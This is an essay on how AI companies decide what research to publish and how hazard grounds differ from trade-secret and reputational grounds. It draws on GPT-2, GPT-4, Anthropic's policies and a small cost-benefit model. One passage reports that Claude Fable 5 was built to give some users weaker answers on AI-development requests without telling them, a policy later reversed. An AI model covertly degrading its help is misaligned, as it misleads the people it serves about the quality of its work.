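# Separating Trade Secrecy from Safety Grounds When AI Companies Decide What to Publish

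## What AI companies withhold, and on what grounds

Companies that build advanced AI systems also do research on them, and outsiders learn about the systems largely from the papers, technical reports, code, and test results the companies choose to release. Publication review is a company's internal process for deciding whether, when, and in what form to publish a piece of research. It may involve a standing committee with written rules or only a manager's signature.

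When AI companies decide what to publish, they often worry that someone could use the research to do harm or that a competitor could use it to catch up. Judging these risks takes different knowledge, since an expert on pathogens has no special insight into market share, and secrecy serves different people in each case. The public has good reason to accept secrecy that prevents harm, but much less reason to accept secrecy that protects revenue and is described as preventing harm. People therefore debate whether those who judge the danger should be independent of those who look after the business, and how outsiders could tell which concern led to a given decision.

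### What a company can hold back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of an AI system into overlapping groups. One is the model itself, including its weights, the numbers produced in training that let anyone with enough hardware run the model. Another helps outsiders analyse risk and includes documentation, information about the training data and evaluation results. A third helps them build a copy and includes a technical paper on the training process, the training code and the configuration settings. A company can release some of these parts and withhold the rest. If it withholds everything about a finding, outsiders may not learn that the finding exists.

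Companies also withhold in different ways. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, distinguish what to release, when to release it, and to whom. A company can publish nothing, redact some of the content, delay release, or restrict access to a limited audience, such as vetted researchers or customers who query a model on the company's servers without receiving the weights. Companies often combine these methods, and the weaker ones can fail. Solaiman cites Stability AI, which at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service; the weights leaked twelve days later.

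Machine-learning researchers feel more strongly about sharing methods than about sharing trained models. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% said the same of the trained model. The survey dates from autumn 2019 and only 17% of those contacted took part, but the gap is wide. A company that withholds its methods therefore departs from a much stronger norm than one that withholds its weights.

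### Hazard, commerce and reputation

A hazard ground is a reason for withholding information based on the harm others could do with it. Suppose a company tests how far its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and finds prompts that draw out useful answers. Publishing those prompts would give them to people who want to make such a weapon. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to one of the field's main conferences, answers this objection with a three-tier scheme in which two tiers require no public release. The objection seems to have become more common. In 2023, Solaiman gave intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons for withholding evaluation results, and listed misuse only among the reasons for withholding code and training details.

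A company has commercial grounds for withholding information if publishing it would harm the company, chiefly because rivals could learn from it. For example, it might withhold training settings that would let a rival reach the same performance with half the computing power.

A company has a reputational ground for withholding research when publishing it could bring embarrassment or legal exposure. Allegations about OpenAI's economic research illustrate this. According to a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four unnamed people claimed that the company had grown hesitant to publish findings on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures. The company replied that it had only widened the team's scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of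 Silencing Research* describes an earlier complaint from Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, who said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. None of this proves that anyone blocked a paper to avoid bad press. But a forecast of job losses wouldn't help a criminal and would help a competitor very little, so if the company did withhold one, neither safety nor trade secrecy would explain it well.

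Companies that withhold information for commercial reasons often protect it as a trade secret. Under both American and European law, information is a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. These criteria apply whether or not the information is dangerous. The holder does not register the secret, and no official reviews the claim unless a dispute goes to court. Publishing a method ends the protection, and anyone may then use the method unless a patent or other right prevents it.

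Companies also have commercial reasons other than trade secrecy for withholding research. A company may delay a paper until it launches a product or files a patent application, while intending to disclose everything eventually.

### From open to selective publication

AI research had strong norms of openness in the 2010s, and the leading conferences pressed authors to release code and data, but the openness was never complete. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few laboratories always published systems that others could run, or enough detail for a straightforward replication, often for practical and commercial reasons. The digital-rights group EFF similarly observed in 2019 that private laboratories already had reason to withhold datasets and code that might contain proprietary information, but that the field's open culture gave them a social incentive to publish anyway. Laboratories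 were already withholding work for commercial reasons and did not need to announce it. At the end of the decade, a prominent laboratory did something new by withholding work and publicly citing danger as the reason.

That laboratory was OpenAI, then a non-profit. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The clause gives no commercial reason for publishing less. Yet in the same document OpenAI commits to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, expects to need substantial resources, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. OpenAI had seen that money could conflict with its mission, but the Charter does not connect that conflict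 to publishing. The clause was still on the company's website in June 2026, although *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which the chief executive published that April, contains no counterpart to it.

The first test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on text from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented the results, and OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model alongside it. The company withheld the dataset, the training code and the full weights, citing the risk of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" and quoting the Charter's clause. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding would limit how many did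 so at first and give the field time for discussion.

In May, OpenAI moved from refusal to what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions with a pause after each to study the effects. It released a 345-million-parameter version to everyone and gave the larger versions to selected partners in AI and security. It then released a version half the size of the full model in August and the full model in November. OpenAI listed some of the factors behind the May decision, including how easily people could use each size to produce coherent text, how soon others might replicate it, what misuse had appeared, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. The list doesn't include the company's competitive position, but because the list was partial, the omission is only weak evidence that competition played no part.

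According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), people in AI policy largely welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model as an attempt to develop norms for risky research, while many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate effort to create hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who founded the widely used software library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. EFF objected that OpenAI had given the full model to a few journalists before researchers, and had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers must consider how their releases could be misused.

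In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use of GPT-2, and that a study by collaborators at Cornell University had found that readers believed the model's articles nearly as often as those of the New York Times. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open replica, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best detectors of generated text. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a consortium that included OpenAI, still thought OpenAI's experiment in withholding it was useful.

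OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits a commercial motive poorly, because it described its method in a paper on the first day and gave away the whole model nine months later. There was some basis for suspicion, though, because in March 2019, a month after the announcement, OpenAI said it would become a "capped-profit" company. The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to dismiss because the favour to journalists fits it, but a sincere fear could have led to the same press strategy. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was in retrospect "misplaced", but a mistaken fear could still have been the real reason for withholding the model.

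OpenAI gave a single reason for withholding the weights, the dataset and the training code. The weights could generate fake news directly, but the dataset and training code would chiefly have helped someone rebuild the model. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons to withhold material of that kind.

Companies continued to withhold work after staged release. Solaiman charted prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end of the range, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher were closed entirely. Solaiman allows that greater risk may explain part of the pattern, but the companies with the most dangerous models also had the most to lose from sharing them, and a chart of release dates cannot separate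 those explanations. Companies later became more restrictive. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and in 2025 the press reported tighter rules on papers at Google DeepMind. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Those forecasts concern models rather than papers, but a company that keeps a model internal has little reason to publish the method behind it.

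### Who takes part in a publication review

A review can involve anyone able to assess one of the grounds for withholding a paper. The authors ask for clearance, and their managers judge whether the work is sound and worth publishing. Safety researchers and security staff look for hazards. Lawyers check patents, contracts and liability, communications staff consider the press, and product staff consider what a rival could copy. Outsiders have to infer most of this from the kind of decision involved, because the companies' public accounts mainly describe how they approve models rather than papers.

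OpenAI (2025) describes a "cross-functional" Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee with authority to delay a major model release. Neither description covers research papers. Google did address research in a 2019 statement that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, saying it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it and weighed the scale of benefit and downside, the nature and uniqueness of the work, and the options for mitigation. The statement lists these hazard factors but leaves open who weighed them and whether the same people also considered Google's commercial interest.

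Mixed membership is defensible. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, agreed that a proper analysis of malicious use needs a cross-functional team with a deep knowledge of the history of related fields. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of researchers also agreed that institutions should practise review. But the question described review as a serious discussion of the ethical implications of publication, so their support does not extend to a product manager's concerns about competitors.

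When the different specialists share a process, a company can easily end up handling the different grounds for withholding together. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, in which companies describe how they manage AI risk, OpenAI sorts risks into types that include security and reputation, and assesses them within one company-wide framework. Academic proposals can also combine the grounds. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes one four-level disclosure scale for both information hazards and commercial confidentiality, and a procedure for adjudicating the hazards.

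A company can legitimately have several reasons for withholding information, but some sound better in public than others, and the company chooses which to give. In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya called for processes to ensure that laboratories "cannot use misuse as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves". If a company weighs all its reasons in one meeting and announces only one, outsiders cannot tell from the announcement which reason was decisive.

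## Telling a hazard from a trade secret

Unlike outsiders, reviewers inside a company can read the disputed passage and work out what would happen if it were published. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as with the weapons prompts and the cheaper training settings described earlier. Many passages are harder to classify, and for those a reviewer needs to know what must be shown to call something a hazard or a trade secret.

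### What a hazard claim must establish

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) starts from the fact that one paper can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. Whether publication does harm on balance depends on which group it helps more.

They first ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from one another, which they call counterfactual possession. They then ask whether attackers could use what they read. A paper may contain everything an attack needs, or only a piece that takes heavy investment to complete. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, since they can learn how to evade a detector from its design. They ask the same questions about defenders, and three more: how many people would start working on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and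 how much it would cost to spread.

Whether publishing a flaw helps defenders depends on the field. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, so publishing the flaw usually helps defenders once the vendor has had time to prepare. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

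Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research is more like research on locks than on software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, for example, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detection tools help less than one might hope. The researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator, found that articles that had got past a detector were harder to catch afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication worsens security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

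Their 2020 conclusion rests on general features of the field, so it cannot settle any single case. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took a similar view of downloadable models in a statement the company published in July 2026. He feared that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence took years, but he wanted tests before release to determine whether a given model posed that danger.

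A reviewer who follows this framework has to name a group of attackers who lack the knowledge and could apply it, and explain why defenders would not gain as much, rather than just say that someone could misuse it.

Shevlane and Dafoe add two rules that make it easier to establish that research is hazardous. They reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result, and tell researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also want reviewers to judge a line of research rather than a single paper. For example, some critics had called GPT-2 harmless because its text was hard to steer, but later models began to remove that limitation. Both rules are sensible, but a company could apply them too broadly, since almost any paper on AI capabilities belongs to a line of research that might one day contribute to harm.

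*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that most firms simply assert secrecy over software, even when the information may not qualify as a trade secret because others know it or could readily find it out. Reviewers should therefore check what is already available to competitors before they accept a secrecy claim, and what is already available to likely attackers before they accept a safety claim. A hazard can remain after the whole field knows the information, if the likely attackers are outside the field. For example, someone who turns scattered published methods into clear instructions tells a rival nothing new but may still help an amateur.

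### Four questions to ask of a passage

The simplest question is who would gain from reading the passage. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A deep scientific insight helps highly capable groups that nearly had it themselves, code helps weaker groups that could not rebuild it from the paper, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. If only a company with a huge computing budget could use a passage, a lone criminal gains nothing from it, and the reviewer should suspect that the reason for withholding it is commercial.

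That inference fails when the attackers are as capable as the rivals. A government with its own AI researchers could use the same training settings as a competing laboratory, and the code of a biology model such as AlphaFold 3 might interest both drug companies and weapon-makers. A commercial gain also does not prove a commercial motive. When OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics quoted by The Next Web attributed Anthropic's position to its economic strategy, though the same article noted that Amodei had argued for years that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. In his July statement, Amodei opposed banning American firms from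 using Chinese open-weight models, even though he conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. This is some evidence against a commercial motive, although he supported chip export controls that would also hold back foreign competitors.

A reviewer can also ask whether the company would still withhold the passage if it had no rivals. It would still hide the weapons prompts, but it would have much less reason to hide the training settings. The answer can only be guessed, and the people best placed to guess have an interest in the result. A "yes" doesn't establish a hazard, because a company without rivals might also hide a finding to avoid embarrassment. There may also be a hazard when the answer is "no", if the danger is that a careless competitor would use the work.

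An easier test is whether the company would show the passage in confidence to a government body or a competitor's safety team. A company worried about weapons prompts has reason to tell other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, but it would not volunteer its training settings to them. The competitor's team is the better test, because a company can often show a trade secret to an official without losing much. According to The Next Web, Anthropic runs a programme called Project Glasswing, in which organisations it has vetted can use its cyber models before others do, so that they can look for security flaws and repair them. This fits both safety and trade secrecy grounds, because the project shares a model rather than research, and the company also sells its products through controlled access. Refusals to share are ambiguous too. Every extra reader of a dangerous document makes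 a leak more likely, and a company might keep a document from officials because it fears an investigation.

The last question is what would end the need for secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that a delay can make a substantial difference if it gives people time to build defences, as it does in computer security. A company that withholds work because it is hazardous should be able to say which defence it is waiting for, whereas a trade secret loses its value when rivals catch up. A reviewer can write the condition down and check it later, so this question is more useful than guessing at motives. However, some hazards have no foreseeable end because no defence exists, so a company's failure to give an end date does not prove that safety is a pretext.

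A company that withholds a model for safety reasons may still release it once others catch up, as Anthropic seems to have done with its first Claude model. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. This timing could suggest a trade secret, but a company chasing revenue would normally launch a product while it was ahead. The delay makes more sense if Anthropic thought the danger was in speeding up other developers.

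### A small model of the decision

The questions above concern motive, but a company can be sincere about a hazard and still withhold work that the public would be better off having. Let H be the harm that withholding prevents, minus any help that publication would give defenders. Let B be the other public benefits lost by withholding, such as scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe leave those benefits out of their framework and warn that they may outweigh the harm to security. Let C be the company's private gain from secrecy.

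Society should withhold if H exceeds B. A company that counts harm in full but only a share *a* of the public benefit withholds if H + C exceeds *a*B. It therefore withholds when it should publish if H lies between *a*B − C and B. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. B is 100 and *a* is 0.3, so the company withholds when H + C exceeds 30.

| H | C | Best for society | What the company does |
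|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | withhold | withhold (140) |
| 40 | 20 | publish | withhold (60) |
| 40 | 0 | publish | withhold (40) |
| 15 | 20 | publish | withhold (35) |
| 15 | 0 | publish | publish (15) |
| 40 | −20 | publish | publish (20) |
| 120 | −100 | withhold | publish (20) |

When H is 15 and C is 20, the company can truthfully announce that someone might misuse the work. But without the commercial gain it would have published despite the hazard, so the announcement is a pretext. When H is 40, the company withholds even if C is zero. Its safety reason is sincere, but the decision is still bad for the public because the company cares too little about what others lose. Excluding commercial staff from the decision would correct the first case but not the second, which requires someone to give B its full weight.

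The model leaves C out of society's test on the assumption that the company's rivals lose what it gains from secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) explains that defenders of trade secrecy oppose mandatory disclosure on the grounds that deterring free-riders encourages innovation. If it does, the public shares in some of C. Counting half of C would add only 10 to society's side in the rows where C is 20, which changes none of the verdicts. The claim about innovation is also open to doubt. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts that industry made the same objection to openness in computer security, where transparency grew anyway and does not appear to have crippled the industry.

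C can also be negative, because publishing can help a company commercially. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories often have commercial incentives to publish, since papers attract investment and talented researchers. A product launch creates similar pressure, because customers want to know what a new model can do.

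OpenAI's founders discussed this trade-off within weeks of starting the organisation. In an email of 2 January 2016, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with enormous computing power build an unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open over time, but thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Elon Musk replied "Yup". When Musk later sued OpenAI, the company responded with a post (OpenAI, 2024). Its main text quoted Sutskever's view that it was fine not to share the science, but ended the quotation before the clause on recruitment. VentureBeat included the clause in its account of the emails.

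In the table, a modest reward for publishing improves the result. At H = 40, a C of −20 leads the company to release work that it would otherwise have wrongly withheld. A C of −70 would make the company's threshold the same as society's. A larger reward leads the company to release work that does more harm than good. At −100, for example, it releases any work whose H is below 130. If the company also discounted harm to others, a smaller reward would have the same effect. The same company can therefore veto some papers and push to publish others for commercial reasons, and a reviewer who looks only for excessive secrecy will miss the harmful releases.

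### The race argument

So far H and C have been separate quantities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reports that insights that let developers train powerful models with fewer resources increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons, and that governments and developers may need to restrict the riskiest of them to prevent misuse. On the race argument, though, helping a competitor can itself be the hazard.

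Wasil and colleagues make a careful case for secrecy. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a very powerful AI system, so much depends on how cautious its first developer is. If ten groups could build one and nine are careful, the tenth may still go ahead. Publishing a better training method helps that group most, because it was furthest behind. It also puts the careful groups under pressure. When twenty laboratories are all within three months of the leader, each is pushed to cut back on safety work, and every cut gives the others a reason to do the same. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company can publish withheld work later. Wasil and colleagues expect secrecy to delay the benefits of AI only slightly, and they think some delay would give safety researchers useful time. On that view H is large and B is small.

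Anthropic adopted a version of this argument as policy. *Core views* defines capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, including work that makes language models more efficient. It says the company generally does not publish this research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It gives no commercial reason, although by then Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude and stood to lose from helping other developers.

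If the race argument is right, the hazard and the trade secret are the same information. Suppose the public benefit of a paper is 20 and two companies withhold it. For the first, H is 30 and C is 10; for the second, H is 10 and C is 30. Both total 40, far above the 6 that each company weighs against it, and both companies can issue the same statement. Only the first is right to withhold, because only its H exceeds the public benefit. The questions from the previous part do little to distinguish the two cases. A rival gains in either case, both grounds disappear if there are no rivals, and both expire when the rivals catch up.

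The argument has weak points even when the company is sincere. Wasil and colleagues say that it relies on the leading companies being relatively responsible, and that if they aren't, concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable. A company that makes the argument is usually the judge of its own responsibility. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that reduced openness could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account.

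Shevlane and Dafoe leave competitive pressures of this kind out of their main analysis, but they suggest extending the framework from attackers to careless users. A company would then have to show that a careless developer could use the method and would not soon discover it independently. The second condition is hard to establish for the strongest competitors, because they are the most likely to discover the method themselves. Secrecy may delay them by only months, though it could hold back weaker developers for longer.

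### What could still separate the grounds

The race argument and commercial interest are both reasons to keep methods secret, but they imply different conduct elsewhere. A company that fears careless developers should be more willing to share methods with a rival it considers careful, while a company guarding its market has most to fear from a strong rival, careful or not. A company that withholds methods even from careful rivals can reply that a shared method can leak, and that sharing speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's 2023 policy was about the overall rate of progress. But a company that gives this reply has to count its own contribution to that rate.

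Holding back the first Claude fits the concern about pace, but critics say the restraint did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then released models that it described as doing so, starting with Claude 3 Opus. *Core views* contains no such promise. It argues that some safety research requires the most advanced models, and says only that the company aims to be thoughtful about demonstrating them. That may excuse building the models, but it does less to explain selling them while keeping the methods secret, unless the sales pay for the safety work. In that case, the safety argument is partly commercial.

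A sharper case arose in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, although it concerned access to a model, not research papers. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. In it, Anthropic said it had limited the model's help with building advanced language models because recent models could accelerate their own development. It added that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban through the model "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic thus gave both safety and a contractual ban on competition as reasons for one restriction, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

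The model would have given these users weaker answers without telling them, whereas its limits on cybersecurity and biology were visible. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the new limits visible too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. The Decoder quoted a similar complaint from Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who took the policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

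The most useful evidence in the case is the fact Howard raised, that the restriction did not bind the company that wrote it. A believer in the race argument could answer that Anthropic takes more care than the developers it was restricting. But the rule, as Willison quoted it, applied to a type of request regardless of how careful the developer was, though Anthropic may have had no practical way to tell careful developers from careless ones. Even so, a company protecting its lead would be expected to restrict others but not itself, and the race argument explains this only if one already trusts Anthropic's judgement of its own care.

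Other evidence favours the company. *Core views* describes techniques for making models more honest and harmless as often "economically valuable", and Anthropic has published such work, including Constitutional AI, a training method that reduces the need for human feedback. A company concerned only with trade secrets would have had reason to keep it secret, though publication also brings recruits and reputation. The timing of an argument can also favour the company. Sutskever set out his version of the race argument when OpenAI was a newly founded non-profit, so he cannot have invented it to protect sales, though this does not show what decided OpenAI's later choices.

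The best evidence comes from decisions that hurt the company's own interests, which are far more reliable than promises. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (IBTimes UK) relayed from the same reporting that employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety, and that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Outsiders can check that statement only when the company holds something back and they can see what it lost by doing so.

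In November 2026, OpenAI gave a safety reason for publishing information that could help its competitors. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports internal measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but said that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading laboratories usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. The scores, for which lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 at a recent milestone. Pachocki wanted the industry to use such measures to set limits on development.

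In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing the information despite the real disadvantage to itself, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had. OpenAI may also gain from the disclosure if other companies adopt its preferred measure. Still, Pachocki named both the commercial ground and the opposing safety ground and said which had prevailed, so readers can dispute how he weighed them. Rivals can also learn from the figures how far OpenAI has got, but not how it got there. This suggests that a company can sometimes publish what the public needs to judge a race without revealing the methods that would speed it up.

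## Decisions that gave safety and competition as one reason

A company gives a mixed ground when it cites both danger and competition without saying how much each counted. Such a statement can be accurate, since the same passage may be both dangerous and valuable. It is also hard to dispute, because the company can cite competition when someone doubts the danger, and danger when someone objects to the commercial motive. In a few cases outsiders have more evidence, because the people involved gave interviews, changed course or released old emails.

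### GPT-4's missing details

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a 98-page paper, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, Achiam and colleagues, 2023). The paper contained many test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the training hardware and computing power, how the dataset was built, and the training method. OpenAI justified this in half a sentence, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such large models.

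OpenAI also planned to show further details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Advisers asked to weigh the two grounds together could conclude that they outweigh the scientific value without deciding whether safety alone would. OpenAI did not name the advisers in the paper or promise to publish their advice.

In interviews published the day after the announcement, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy. He told Fortune that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). He told The Verge that both reasons were self-evident but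 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to do the same.

These statements are credible because they emphasise the less flattering reason, which a spokesman has little cause to invent. They suggest that OpenAI would have withheld the details for commercial reasons alone. They do not show that safety played no part, or what OpenAI would have done without rivals. Calling the sentence in the paper a pretext would also be unfair, since it lists competition first and the chief scientist readily explained the order. But someone who read only the paper could reasonably have concluded that safety mattered as much as competition.

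The list of withheld items also fits the commercial ground better than the safety one. Sutskever's safety argument in The Verge was mostly about open-sourcing, which would give anyone access to a powerful model. OpenAI had withheld much more than the model, including basic facts such as its size. Knowing the parameter count would not help a criminal, and only an organisation with enormous computing power could have used the training method. The race argument would apply to such organisations, but in these interviews Sutskever spoke of the harm people could do with the models and mentioned rivals only as commercial competitors.

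Meanwhile, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 from the start, although Kahn noted that the model could help someone find ways to make improvised chemical weapons or explosives from household products. Sutskever defended the release as appropriate given the model's guardrails, the terms of use and the company's monitoring. A company can consistently sell a model while hiding how it works, because it can tighten the guardrails on a hosted product but cannot recall a published method. However, the hazard OpenAI could describe most concretely came from the product it was selling.

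OpenAI also kept the model's carbon footprint secret. The likely connection to safety or competition is that a rival could use energy figures to estimate how much computing power the model required. Withholding an item that looks harmless may therefore protect another item, so a reviewer has to ask what a reader could work out from each one.

Some people suspected that fear of legal liability was a third reason. OpenAI had trained earlier GPT models on text from the web, which probably included copyrighted work, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. Vincent asked Sutskever whether liability was one reason OpenAI would not describe its training data. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the company could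 rule out pirated material in the data. His silence is weak evidence, since a lawyer would advise it whatever the data contained. If liability did play a part, OpenAI left a reputational reason out of its explanation, and readers had little cause to look for one because OpenAI had already given two other reasons.

Critics argued that the secrecy made GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said that people needed to know about the training data to judge where the model would fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a business right to keep its methods secret, but asked how outside researchers could then propose fixes. Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that wider study would improve safeguards, and OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access to its systems for that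 purpose. Such access lets researchers find failures but may not let them trace the causes to the training data.

Jess Whittlestone, who had warned in 2019 that laboratories could cite misuse as an excuse, thought OpenAI's reasons were good. She objected to individual companies making such decisions alone, which applies even if OpenAI's reasons were sincere, and wanted independent third parties to scrutinise the decisions.

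### What the 2016 email adds

Vincent also asked why OpenAI had become less open. Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said that anyone who expected AI to become extremely powerful should see that open-sourcing it was a bad idea.

His January 2016 email to Elon Musk shows that he had seen this at the beginning. In the copy published by Internal Tech Emails, he was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities grow extremely fast. His warning about sharing everything assumed such a takeoff, and also that a safe system would be harder to build than an unsafe one. He already planned for OpenAI to share less as AI came closer, so the change he described in 2023 as correcting a mistake was close to what he had proposed privately seven years before.

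He may have meant that the public promise was the mistake, since OpenAI's founders had announced that they would "freely collaborate" with others. But in its 2024 reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI used the email to argue that its mission had never implied open-sourcing the most advanced AI. It is hard to argue that the company had always meant to close and also that it was wrong to be open.

The main text of that reply left out the words about recruitment, so anyone who read only that text would have seen a policy based on safety and benefit to everyone, with no sign that openness had served the organisation's own needs. But the company did not hide the clause, because it also posted copies of the emails, on which VentureBeat based *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*.

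The email shows that Sutskever already feared misuse in 2016, as he did in 2023. Between those years, OpenAI's commercial interest shifted from publishing, when it needed to attract researchers, to secrecy, once it had a valuable product. According to OpenAI, the founders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year and decided to create a for-profit entity. Apart from the delay over GPT-2, the company's openness changed in line with its commercial interest.

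That pattern doesn't prove that commercial reasons were decisive. Models also became far more capable over those seven years, so the safety and commercial reasons for sharing less grew stronger together. Sutskever had already written in 2016 that OpenAI should share less as AI came closer. The email does show that a company can sincerely hold a safety concern for years without acting on it while openness is useful to it.

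### AlphaFold 3 and its missing code

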